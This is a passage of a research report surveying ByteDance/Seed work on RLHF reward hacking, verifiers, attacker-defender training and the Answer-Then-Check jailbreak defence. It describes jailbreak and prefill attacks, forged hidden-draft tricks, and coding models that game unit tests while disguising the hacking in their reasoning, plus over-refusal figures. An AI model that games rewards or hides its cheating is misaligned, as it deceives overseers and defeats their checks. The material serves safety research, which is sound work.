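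*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the scoring. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. One model did so only 21% of the time when the exploit was to remove expressions of uncertainty. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of exploit.

### Comparing each answer with the model's earlier ones

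Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple correction in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Three of the six authors worked at ByteDance Research, including Yuanshun Yao and Yang Liu, who also wrote the 2023 unlearning paper. The first author, Wei Shen of Fudan University, was an intern there.

Before reinforcement learning starts, the SFT model writes $k$ answers to every training prompt, and the reward model scores them. During training, the software subtracts their average from the score of each new answer:

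$$r^{\text{RL}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r\big(x, y_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

The chat model now earns a reward for improving on its earlier answers, and gains nothing from prompts where the reward model scores every answer highly. This makes sense because the pairwise loss leaves the overall level of scores on each prompt arbitrary. The researchers then rescale the result to the size of the original reward, since smaller rewards would slow learning.

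The paper also gives a theoretical argument, using the simplifying assumption that every reward is 0 or 1. The expected contrastive reward is then proportional to $1 - c_0 - c_1$, where $c_0$ is the chance that the reward model gives a bad answer a 1 and $c_1$ is the chance that it gives a good answer a 0. If both are 10%, the factor is 0.8; if both are 40%, it is 0.2. Prompts on which the reward model makes more errors therefore count for less. This argument for the method is weaker than it looks, because in ordinary RLHF the same errors shrink the average gap between good and bad answers by the same factor.

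Subtracting a baseline can make training steadier, but it cannot correct the order of two answers to the same prompt. In the Australian example, it subtracts the same number from both scores, so the essay about Sydney still scores 0.94 higher, even though the capital is Canberra.

The new method still improved results, though unevenly. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B models and had GPT-4 compare their answers, with three people deciding the cases where GPT-4 was inconsistent or called a tie. On about 100 prompts testing harmlessness, the method beat ordinary PPO in 32.4% of comparisons, lost in 14.7% and tied in the rest. On a separate safety dataset, the margin was much narrower, at 36.7% to 30.6%. The paper gives two different figures for the method's lead on helpfulness prompts, 23 points and 18.5. By the second measure, the lead was only 2.9 points when the method used one baseline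 answer per prompt instead of five.

The best safety result was on RED-EVAL, a set of jailbreak tests, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time after SFT, 11.6% after PPO and 4.3% after PPO with contrastive rewards. Most of the improvement over PPO was on attacks that present the harmful request as part of a staged conversation, whose success rate fell from 23.9% to 10.1%. The score on MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark, barely changed (6.88 to 6.90), so the model didn't become safer by getting worse at conversation. It could still have become more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, which neither benchmark measures.

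### Rewards with an answer to check against

A year later, Seed studied the problem at a much larger scale, training models with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters for *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). All eight authors gave Seed as their affiliation. The first, again named Wei Shen, is probably the former intern.

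They compared several sources of reward:

- A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer a score on its own, as described above.
- A generative reward model compares an answer with a reference and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that they are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, it is the best of several answers from the SFT model, as chosen by the Bradley–Terry model.
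- A reasoning task verifier checks an answer directly, for example by running a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code.

The team first added five million new prompts to its original one million, but the model did not improve. Its test scores peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined. To find out why, the researchers examined the rewards on the new prompts. About 90% were above 0.5, meaning that the reward model rated the chat model's answers above references that should have been close to the best available. People who read the high-scoring answers found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns of wording that raised the score. Hacking was more frequent and more severe in answers with higher scores.

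This diagnosis gives developers a warning sign to look for before a long training run. The researchers also used it to choose their data. Their method, Pre-PPO, adjusts the scores of new prompts for differences between subjects, then adds only the lowest-scoring 10% to the original set. Keeping 20% or 50% made the results worse. Similarly, in the 2024 experiments, contrastive rewards helped most on prompts where the SFT model scored poorly.

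The second change was to train the model on programming alone first, then add mathematics, then everything else. Test scores rose throughout the run on tasks with a verifier. On tasks scored by the generative reward model with a known answer, they rose until about step 2,800. On tasks scored by the Bradley–Terry model, or by a generative reward model without a known answer, they stopped rising at about step 2,100 and then fell. These figures probably overstate the effect of the reward, because the tasks also differed, and programming may have had more room for improvement than creative writing.

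Part of the reason may be that a known answer makes small differences easier to detect, such as a single wrong digit that makes a mathematical answer wrong. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how many edits it would take to turn one into another. Without a known answer, the reward model gave clearly different scores only to answers that differed a lot in wording. Verifiers, and to a lesser extent reward models with a known answer, also did so for nearly identical answers.

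The two changes together raised the overall score by 1.1 to 1.4 points in all four automated comparisons, for example from 34.0 to 35.4 for the large model on the harder test set. Pre-PPO alone accounted for 1.1 of those 1.4 points. The large model's overall rating from human judges rose from 64.4 to 67.6, a statistically significant difference. Of the five categories they judged, only science and mathematics showed a significant gain.

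Shen and colleagues write that reward hacking can occur with any reward model short of a perfect verifier, and they try to get as much improvement as possible before it begins. They selected the best checkpoint from each run, so a decline after the peak did not count against either method. Selecting checkpoints this way is reasonable for building a product, but it requires tests that show when the decline begins. The categories in their test sets include reasoning, science, programming and knowledge, but not safety.

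### Seed's two answer verifiers

Checking mathematical answers is hard because a correct answer can take many forms. For example, a rule that compares text would reject 524288 when the reference answer is $2^{19}$. A week after the data-scaling paper, Seed described its solution in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the report on a reasoning model that Seed also lists under its earlier name, Seed-Thinking-v1.5.

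The first verifier, Seed-Verifier, is a language model that follows rules written by people. It receives the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and returns "YES" if the two answers mean the same thing. The second, Seed-Thinking-Verifier, reasons in writing before it decides. Seed trained it with reinforcement learning alongside ordinary mathematics problems, since software can mark its verdicts right or wrong.

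| Verifier | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on 456 hand-labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | over 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | over 99% | 99.3% |

On the second test, the first verifier made about 79 mistakes and the second verifier made three. Seed chose the 456 examples from cases the first verifier could not handle consistently, so the gap is much wider than it would be on ordinary answers. These are still the cases that matter for training, because a chat model trained to score well will produce more of whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

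The report also credits written reasoning with making the verifier harder to hack. This is plausible, but the accuracy test doesn't establish it because the test used a fixed set of 456 answers. Resistance to hacking depends on how well a verifier judges answers from a model that has trained against it for thousands of steps. The reasoning also uses a lot of computing time, which Seed considered justified.

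Seed also turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones so that the model could not earn rewards by guessing. It used strong reasoning models to find reference answers that might be wrong and had human experts check them. For creative writing and other tasks with no single right answer, it kept a generative reward model that compares two answers at a time. This made training more stable when those tasks were mixed with ones that have a single right answer, perhaps because the comparisons produced fewer extreme scores.

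### How models cheat verifiers

Shen and colleagues put programming first partly because they considered unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right output, harder to hack than other rewards. Later experiments show how much that resistance to hacking depends on the tests. In *hacktrace* (2026), seven of ten training runs without the paper's countermeasure ended in hacking. In those seven, the model scored 90% to 100% on the visible tests but only 1.7% on the full set. With the countermeasure, two of ten runs ended in hacking, and seven runs without hacking scored 23% to 45% on the full set.

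Forbidding reward hacking doesn't reliably stop it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four base models on programming with instructions that ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. All four learned to hack. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking, but the models' written reasoning then often hid or disguised it. One model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks, yet described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. A developer who monitored only the reasoning could miss the hacking.

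Stronger verification therefore requires protecting the tests as well as improving them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes evaluating code in a separate environment that the model could not alter, and removing project history that might reveal the solution. A second model then examined the code that passed, and any confirmed hack earned no reward. Such measures matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may be able to edit the files that decide its score.

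### Training an attacker and a defender together

In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (June 2024), Zheng, Guo and colleagues trained one model to write harmful prompts and another to answer them safely. This is the ByteDance paper closest to the new department's plan for automated attack and defence. Five of its 13 authors, including Yao, Liu and Hang Li, were at ByteDance Research, and the others were at Fudan and Northwestern universities.

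Ordinary RLHF uses a fixed list of prompts, and once the model handles them well it has little left to learn. In the game, the attacker $\mu$ keeps looking for prompts on which the current defender $\pi$ does badly:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big]$$

The reward $r$ is the probability, according to a toxicity classifier, that the defender's answer is safe. The researchers trained the attacker to lower $r$ and the defender to raise it. $R_{\text{div}}$ rewards the attacker for prompts that differ from its earlier ones in both wording and meaning. Training alternated between 200 steps for the defender and 400 for the attacker, with a KL penalty to keep each model close to its previous version.

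Without the diversity reward, the attacker tends to find one effective kind of prompt and repeat it, so the defender learns to handle only that kind. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Defender's training | Anthropic red-team prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Salad-Bench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 10.9 | 8.3 | 24.1 | 16.7 |
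| Game without diversity reward | 9.3 | 7.8 | 21.9 | 15.4 |
| Game with diversity reward | 4.5 | 3.4 | 14.4 | 10.4 |

The game alone was only slightly better than RLHF. With the diversity reward, it cut successful attacks by more than half on the first two datasets and by over a third on the others. The jailbreak result is especially encouraging because the researchers split that dataset by attack method and kept less common types for the test. About one in seven ToxicChat prompts still drew a harmful answer.

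The attacker also improved. The researchers had it rewrite existing harmful prompts and tried the new versions on three other models. The rewritten prompts succeeded 41% to 53% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 16% to 21% for the originals and 33% to 38% for an attacker trained by ordinary RLHF against a fixed target. A developer could therefore use the attacker to test other models.

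Zheng and colleagues also prove that the game approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The gap to equilibrium after $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof applies to the average of the models from all rounds and assumes that every training step finds the best possible solution. The experiments used the final models instead, so they are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

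Even if training reaches a perfect equilibrium, the defender can learn to give harmful answers that the classifier mistakes for safe ones, just as the chat model in the earlier example learned to write about Sydney. One of the paper's two measures of success is also a toxicity classifier's score, so the experiments could miss some of this hacking. The reward doesn't measure helpfulness, so a refusal can earn the highest reward on every prompt. Only the KL penalty discourages this, and the paper leaves helpfulness to future work. A company using the method on a product would have to add harmless prompts and a reward for answering them.

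### How capability research can help with safety

The two-player game was safety research. Contrastive rewards served both safety and capability, since the researchers tested helpfulness and summarization as well as jailbreaks. Seed's two papers from 2025 were mainly about capability. *Seed1.5-Thinking* includes safety examples in its SFT data, but its verifiers check answers to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

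Their methods will not transfer easily to conversation. A unit test can't determine whether a paragraph of chemistry will help a student or a poisoner, and people may disagree about it. Safety in conversation therefore has to rely largely on rewards without a known answer, which stopped working earliest in Seed's experiments. A verifier that reasons could compare a reply with a written safety rule instead of a reference answer, but Seed's 99.3% accuracy on answers to science problems is weak evidence of how well that would work.

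The research is more directly useful for agents, because developers can turn some safety rules into verifiers. For example, software can check whether an agent deleted a file outside its assigned folder or sent a payment without approval. The same methods would also help prevent a coding agent from learning to tamper with its tests, which would be dangerous in a company's real systems. Seed finds hacked answers by having people start with those that score suspiciously well and read them, and this approach would work for any reward, including one for safety.

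## Training a model to draft an answer and check it before replying

Many jailbreaks hide what the user wants. A request for help forging an identity card may be framed as a research question or a scene in a novel, and a model that looks only at the request can miss its purpose. The answer is harder to disguise, because any useful reply has to describe how to forge the card. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a defence called Answer-Then-Check. The model drafts an answer that the user can't see, compares it with written safety policies, and then replies.

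The paper first appeared in September 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2026. Two of its four authors, Xiaojun Xu and Hang Li, were at Seed. Xu had also worked on the 2023 unlearning paper. The other two, Chentao Cao and Bo Han, were at Hong Kong Baptist University, though Cao did the work at Seed.

### The three parts of a response

Every response follows a template:

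1. The intended answer summary says in one to five sentences what the model would tell the user if it simply answered. The model writes it even when the request is harmful.
2. The safety analysis names the most relevant policy and explains whether the summary breaks it. There are 14 policies, on subjects such as violent crime, privacy, self-harm and "indiscriminate weapons".
3. The final reply is a full answer if the summary passed the check. Otherwise it is usually a fixed refusal: "Sorry, I cannot answer as it violates my output policy."

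Markers in the text separate the first two parts from the third, so software can remove them before the user sees anything.

One of the paper's examples is the question "How can I kill a Python process?", which a model might refuse because of the word "kill". The trained model's summary outlines how to stop a running program on different operating systems. In its analysis, the model checks the policies on crime and weapons and finds that neither applies. It then gives the instructions.

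In another example, a user claims to be a researcher and asks how people have got sexual images past Facebook's filters. The original model objects to the question but then lists the techniques. The trained model lists similar techniques in its hidden summary, decides that they break the policy on sexual content, and refuses. Its reasoning is odd, because that policy concerns erotica and the user had asked about evading a filter. The written analysis can therefore misidentify what is wrong with a request even when it leads to a defensible decision.

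### Building the dataset

The researchers taught models this template through SFT on a dataset called ReSA. They began with WildJailbreak, an existing collection of 262,000 prompts with answers. To add variety, they applied each of three automated jailbreak methods to 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, and added 1,000 ordinary exam questions of a kind that models tend to refuse.

The researchers next generated the intended answers. Most chat models refuse harmful requests, so they used Dolphin, a model trained without refusals, to answer the harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered the harmless prompts and summarized all the answers. Llama Guard 3, a guard model (one that classifies text as safe or unsafe), then checked the answers. The researchers kept only the harmful prompts with unsafe answers and the harmless prompts with safe answers.

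Another ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the safety analyses. For a harmful prompt, it was told which policy the summary broke and had to explain why. For a harmless prompt, it was given all 14 policies and had to explain why the summary broke none of them. The model was therefore justifying a verdict it had already received, which depended on Llama Guard. A final filter removed analyses that contradicted themselves, such as those that found nothing wrong with a summary but labeled it unsafe. A consistent argument for a wrong verdict would still pass.

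As Cao and colleagues report, 80,426 examples remained:

| Kind of query | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | Openly asks for something harmful | 12,412 |
| Plain benign | Ordinary harmless question | 16,179 |
| Adversarial harmful | Harmful request disguised by a jailbreak | 22,763 |
| Adversarial benign | Harmless request that looks like a jailbreak | 29,072 |

The largest group is meant to prevent over-refusal. If every role-play prompt in the data hid a harmful request, a model could learn to refuse all role-play. Including harmless prompts of the same form makes the model's decision to refuse depend more on what it would say.

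ByteDance Seed has published ReSA on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In May 2026 the dataset's page listed about 79,700 rows, slightly fewer than the paper's total.

### Safe completion for self-harm

A fixed refusal can be a bad reply to someone who is thinking about suicide. Cao's team instead wanted "safe completion", a supportive reply that gives no harmful information. They found 524 self-harm prompts in the training data, 167 plain and 357 disguised by jailbreaks, and replaced the refusals. For the plain prompts, they used an ordinary model's replies, which were already fairly good. For the disguised prompts, they showed a model the plain request behind the jailbreak and told it to decline the unsafe part, say that the person is not alone and that help is available, and advise seeking immediate help if the danger is imminent.

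They tested the trained models on 153 jailbroken self-harm prompts, using two language models as judges. The judges preferred the Llama model's replies to a plain refusal about 95% of the time, and the Qwen model's replies 88% or 91% of the time, depending on the judge. They had instructed the judges to look for support, which a plain refusal doesn't offer, so this preference is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that a few hundred examples were enough for the models to recognise the need for support behind a jailbreak.

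OpenAI uses the same term, "safe completion", more broadly. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing only between full compliance and refusal works badly for dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would help an attacker. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which introduces the method as part of GPT-5, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The user could be planning a holiday display or building explosives. ReSA teaches an alternative to full compliance and refusal only for self-harm. A model trained with ReSA would normally either answer a question about pathogens in full or refuse it, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to use ReSA against CBRN misuse.

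### Skipping the check for ordinary questions

Drafting and checking take time, and most questions don't need either. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the trained Qwen model wrote 911 tokens per response, compared with 550 for the original, and took 77 seconds to finish the test instead of 58. On harmful prompts the trained model was faster, taking 46 seconds instead of 177, because it refused in a sentence, while the original, once jailbroken, often kept writing until it reached the length limit.

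The adaptive version removes most of the extra time. The researchers added 1,000 general examples with direct replies to teach the model to skip the draft and the check for normal questions. With this version, the mathematics test took 62 seconds.

On average, the adaptive model was about as safe as the original version, as Cao's team report, but under the hardest of the four conditions they tested, the Llama model's share of unsafe replies rose from 10.2% to 14.4%. An increase is unsurprising, because the adaptive model has to decide from the prompt alone whether a check is necessary. A jailbreak that makes a harmful request look ordinary could lead it to skip the draft that would have exposed the request as harmful.

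### The reinforcement learning reward

The researchers also trained a second version with reinforcement learning, which the paper calls ReSA-RL. It used GRPO, an algorithm that generates several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depends on the type of query:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.45\,(S_{\text{draft}} + S_{\text{reply}}) + 0.1\,F & \text{harmful} \\ 0.225\,(S_{\text{draft}} + S_{\text{reply}}) + 0.45\,A + 0.1\,F & \text{benign} \\ 0.5\,A + 0.5\,F & \text{normal} \end{cases}$$

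Each term is 0 or 1. $S_{\text{draft}}$ is 1 if Llama Guard classifies the summary as safe, and $S_{\text{reply}}$ is 1 if it classifies the final reply as safe. $A$ is 1 if a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used to detect refusals, classifies the reply as answering the question. $F$ is 1 if the output has the right format, with all three parts for harmful and benign queries and a direct reply for normal ones. "Benign" queries are harmless but closer to the borderline than "normal" ones.

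Suppose a user asks for something harmful. The model's hidden summary outlines a dangerous answer, but the model then notices the problem and refuses in the correct format. The draft scores 0 and the reply scores 1, so the reward is $0.45 \times (0 + 1) + 0.1 = 0.55$. Other outcomes give:

| Query | Draft | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Unsafe | Unsafe answer | 0.10 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | Refusal | 0.55 |
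| Harmful | Safe | Refusal | 1.00 |
| Benign | Safe | Refusal | 0.55 |
| Benign | Safe | Safe answer | 1.00 |
| Normal | Unnecessary draft and check | Answer | 0.50 |
| Normal | None | Answer | 1.00 |

GRPO generated eight responses per prompt. If all eight final answers refuse a harmful request but only four of the drafts are safe, the average reward is 0.775. The four responses with unsafe drafts score 0.225 below that average, so training makes them less likely, even though the user would see a refusal either way.

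The SFT model exposes a harmful request by drafting a harmful answer, whereas the reinforcement learning version learns not to draft one, and its training prompt also includes an instruction to keep the summary safe. It must therefore recognise the danger before or during drafting, so its success is not strong evidence that drafting a harmful answer helps the model catch the request. A run with the same safety rewards but no draft would help show whether the draft or the rewards explain the success, but the paper's comparison of 13 defences doesn't include one.

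The reward may also discourage safe completion. A supportive reply to a self-harm request can't get a higher reward than a fixed refusal, and the training prompt includes an instruction to give the refusal. The paper reports safe-completion results only for the SFT models.

### Results against jailbreaks

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models, and tested them on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The researchers sent each request as written and under seven forms of attack. Some attacks hid the request in a fictional scenario or used a misleading justification. Others had another model rewrite the prompt, in several cases repeatedly and in response to the target's answers.

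The 13 rival defences were four fine-tuned models, two guard models that inspect finished answers, three general models from other companies, two of those general models with a prompt that puts safety first, and two reasoning models instructed to consider safety. The table covers the defences that the researchers tested most fully, all on Llama 3.1 8B. Safety is the percentage of replies that Llama Guard judged safe. The second-to-last column is the average of three tests of harmless requests that models often refuse, and the last column is the average of three tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

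| Defence | Safe, repeated rewriting | Safe, average of eight conditions | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.2 | 50.1 | 93.3 | 61.9 |
| Llama Guard on finished answers | 50.8 | 78.1 | 92.5 | 61.6 |
| SFT on WildJailbreak | 32.9 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 54.5 |
| STAIR-DPO | 42.2 | 82.0 | 77.0 | 61.4 |
| ReSA, SFT | 69.7 | 90.5 | 95.0 | 59.8 |
| ReSA, reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 99.3 | 96.8 | 57.6 |

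STAIR-DPO, which also trains a model to reason about safety, came closest to ReSA on average, but it refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests, including one asking how to "kill the lights" in a room. The ReSA models were safer than the original model and refused fewer harmless requests, a combination safety training often fails to achieve.

The trained models lost some general ability. The Llama model's average score fell by 2 points after SFT and by 4 points after reinforcement learning, with mathematics dropping from 50.6% to 46.2% after reinforcement learning. Qwen's average fell by 2.5 points after SFT and by 2 points after reinforcement learning. Including more mathematics and code in the training data might avoid some of these losses.

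Llama Guard filtered the training data, supplied the safety reward during reinforcement learning and scored the results, so reward hacking could have inflated the scores. Cao and colleagues therefore also used two other automated judges, which gave the reinforcement learning version of the Llama model average scores of 98.3% and 99.6%. These scores make it unlikely that the model succeeded mainly by exploiting Llama Guard's errors.

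The judges' ratings differed more for the SFT model. Under repeated rewriting, Llama Guard rated 30% of its replies unsafe, while another classifier rated only 10% unsafe. Llama Guard also sometimes marked a plain refusal as unsafe because the request itself was so alarming, so differences of about a point between defences scoring near 100% mean little.

The comparison with commercial models is weaker evidence than it looks. On two kinds of attack, the SFT version of Llama gave safe replies 93.3% of the time, against 89.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 43.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 35.3% for DeepSeek-V3. But Llama had been trained on ReSA, which contains thousands of examples of both kinds of attack. The researchers had also developed one set of prompts against GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, which may have made those prompts especially effective against GPT-4.1. The three other models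 all date from the first half of 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

### How much the draft contributes

OpenAI had already taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason through the relevant parts before replying, a method described in its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024). According to BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a separate judge model scores the answers against the specification, and those scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

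Deliberative alignment has the model reason about the user's request, and the model may draft a safer reply while reasoning. Answer-Then-Check, the ByteDance method, requires the model to attempt an answer first and then check it. It also didn't need an existing reasoning model to produce its training data.

To compare the two approaches, Cao's team built their own version of deliberative alignment. It used the same queries and the same model to write the analyses, but each analysis discussed the prompt and there was no draft. This is the best test of the draft in the paper. On two kinds of attack, with 626 prompts in total, the published percentages correspond to these numbers of unsafe replies:

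| Model | Unsafe replies out of 626 |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 313 |
| Trained to analyse the prompt | 62 |
| Trained to draft, then analyse the draft | 42 |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from training on a varied set of jailbreaks and on explicit reasoning about policies. Adding the draft removed about a third of the remaining failures. The experiment doesn't show that ReSA beats OpenAI's method, because ByteDance's version of it left out the reinforcement learning stage.

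In another experiment, the researchers separated the effect of the template from that of more varied data. Qwen trained on only the 63,000 ReSA examples from WildJailbreak gave safe replies 75.5% of the time on average, compared with 64.9% after SFT on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples with their ordinary answers. Training on the full ReSA dataset, which includes three additional kinds of jailbreak, raised the figure to 89.5%, so variety added more than the template did.

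A result in the paper's table contradicts its claim that the smaller ReSA set beat ordinary WildJailbreak training against every attack. Against an attack based on ready-made templates, one judge rated 75.1% of the ReSA model's replies safe, compared with 99.4% for the WildJailbreak model.

The researchers also found that 500 randomly chosen examples gave results close to those of the full dataset. One explanation is that the model can already recognize much of what is harmful and mostly needs training in drafting and checking. The finding is useful to small developers, but the model went through the small sets 15 times instead of twice, and the test covered only unmodified requests and three kinds of attack, none of which adapted to the model. It is still unknown how well 500 examples would protect against repeated rewriting of requests, where even the full SFT version struggled.

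Later research supports the emphasis on how a model reasons. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* that training on safe responses copied directly from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did little for safety. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained on another dataset of R1's reasoning still often gave harmful answers, and that training with the paper's own fixed reasoning structure worked better. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) has the model decide about safety before it starts reasoning, which is the opposite of ReSA's approach.

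Independent tests of ReSA are hard to find. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, compares six SFT methods but does not include ReSA. The dataset's page appeared to show 504 downloads and four likes in May 2026. The evidence for the method therefore comes almost entirely from its developers, who tested it on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Nothing in the ReSA paper indicates that Seed uses the method in Doubao.

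### Harmful text in the hidden draft

A drawback of the SFT version is that when asked openly for something harmful, it first writes a short outline of the answer, whereas the original model would usually refuse straight away. A third automated judge, which scores text from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest), gave the drafts an average of 0.79. Drafts for plain harmful requests scored lowest, at 0.62, because nothing in the prompt disguised the subject.

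Cao and colleagues point out that a provider can delete the draft before showing the reply. This works for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not once the model's parameters are public, because anyone running the model can read all its output. The draft summaries are brief and often vague, which limits the harm, but an outline of the right steps can still help someone who knows part of the subject.

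Several groups now treat unsafe reasoning as a fault even when the final reply is safe. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, call this superficial safety alignment and train on the model's internal states to suppress it. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention*, also argues for aligning the reasoning explicitly. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an earlier method, RECAP, made final answers safer but left the reasoning largely unsafe.

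ReSA's reinforcement learning version answers this objection fairly well. Its drafts had an average safety score of 0.995 from a different judge than the one that supplied the reward. The separate reward for the draft was probably important. According to *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), standard reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, made final answers safe but consistently failed to make the reasoning safe. A company that wanted to publish a model's parameters would have good reason to choose ReSA's reinforcement learning version, despite its lower score in mathematics.

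### What gets past the check

A jailbreak can also defeat the check by making the draft look harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the user disguises a question about explosives as a survival story. The summary mentions only improving a "container" for defence, and the model finds no violation in its analysis. Cao and colleagues consider this an ambiguous case that might mislead a human reviewer too.

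They measured how often the SFT version of Llama wrote a harmful summary and then judged it safe. It did this for none of the plain requests, but for 8% of the prompts (about 25 of 313) from the hardest attack in this test. The same attack produced about 32 unsafe replies in total, so mistaken checks may explain most of them. Because the 8% is a share of all prompts, including those with harmless drafts, the check must have missed a larger share of the harmful drafts.

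Using a summary makes this problem worse. The dangerous part of an answer is often a detail, such as a quantity or the order of the steps, and a summary of a few sentences can leave it out. Once the summary passes, the model writes the full reply without another check. Checking a complete draft would be safer but take much longer. Any-Depth Alignment, which works while the model is writing, could help with replies that turn out more harmful than their summaries.

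An attacker can also imitate the model's hidden notes. When the researchers added a forged, empty draft to prompts from the hardest attack in this test, the share of unsafe replies rose from 10% to 22%. They suggest rejecting any user message that contains the special markers, which is easy and should stop this forgery. It would not stop someone who runs the model on their own computer and can write the beginning of its response directly.

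### Agents

All these tests involve a single prompt and a written reply, and none covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. *ReasAlign* (2026) tested whether safety reasoning helps prevent these attacks. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 66.9% of the time against a model trained only on the final answers and 1.1% of the time against a model trained on the same data with reasoning included. On another, including reasoning reduced the success rate from 21.8% to 3.6%. The method differs from ReSA, but the results make it plausible that a similar check could protect agents.

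Adapting ReSA to agents would require new policies. Most of its 14 policies concern the content of a reply. They include abuse of code interpreters, but none covers spending money without permission or deleting the wrong file. An agent would also need to draft its next action instead of a reply, and could check that draft against the user's instructions. The check would have to come before every consequential action, because an agent can't withdraw a payment. It would also need to consider earlier steps, because an agent may be allowed to copy a customer list and to send an email, but not to email the list to a stranger.

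## Detecting harmful answers while they are being written

Answer-Then-Check examines a short summary before the model replies, so it can miss harm that appears only in the full text. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) proposed checking the reply itself at regular intervals while the model writes it. The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at ICLR 2026. Three of the five authors gave Seed as an affiliation, including Xiaojun Xu, who also worked on Answer-Then-Check.

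### Why refusals stop working after the first few words

Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but that rate fell to 5.4% when they forced every answer to begin with "I cannot fulfill". The same opening reduced the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 2.7%. Models learn in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can produce good test results by teaching little more than an opening phrase.

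Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions on the same harmful answers, token by token. The next-token probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment, and the usual training stages do little to prevent it. People who write SFT examples don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely has one to penalise.

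A prefill attack exploits this by supplying the start of the model's answer, as though the model had already agreed, and letting the model continue. In the 2024 experiments, the success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of prefilled tokens grew. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a prefilled opening has a similar effect on a base model with no safety training. The attack therefore seems to rely mostly on the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, not on disabling a safety mechanism.

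Other attacks exploit the same weakness. Many jailbreak prompts are designed to make the model more likely to open agreeably, and harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of an answer most. Six fine-tuning updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Qi and colleagues' remedy, deep alignment, trains the model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. It helps mainly against short prefills. When Zhang and colleagues prefilled 500 tokens, a deeply aligned version of Gemma 2 refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the dataset. Later training methods do better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports much stronger suppression of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. But in *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to decide before answering whether to refuse, protection still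 weakened as the attacker supplied more of the answer.

### Re-inserting the assistant header

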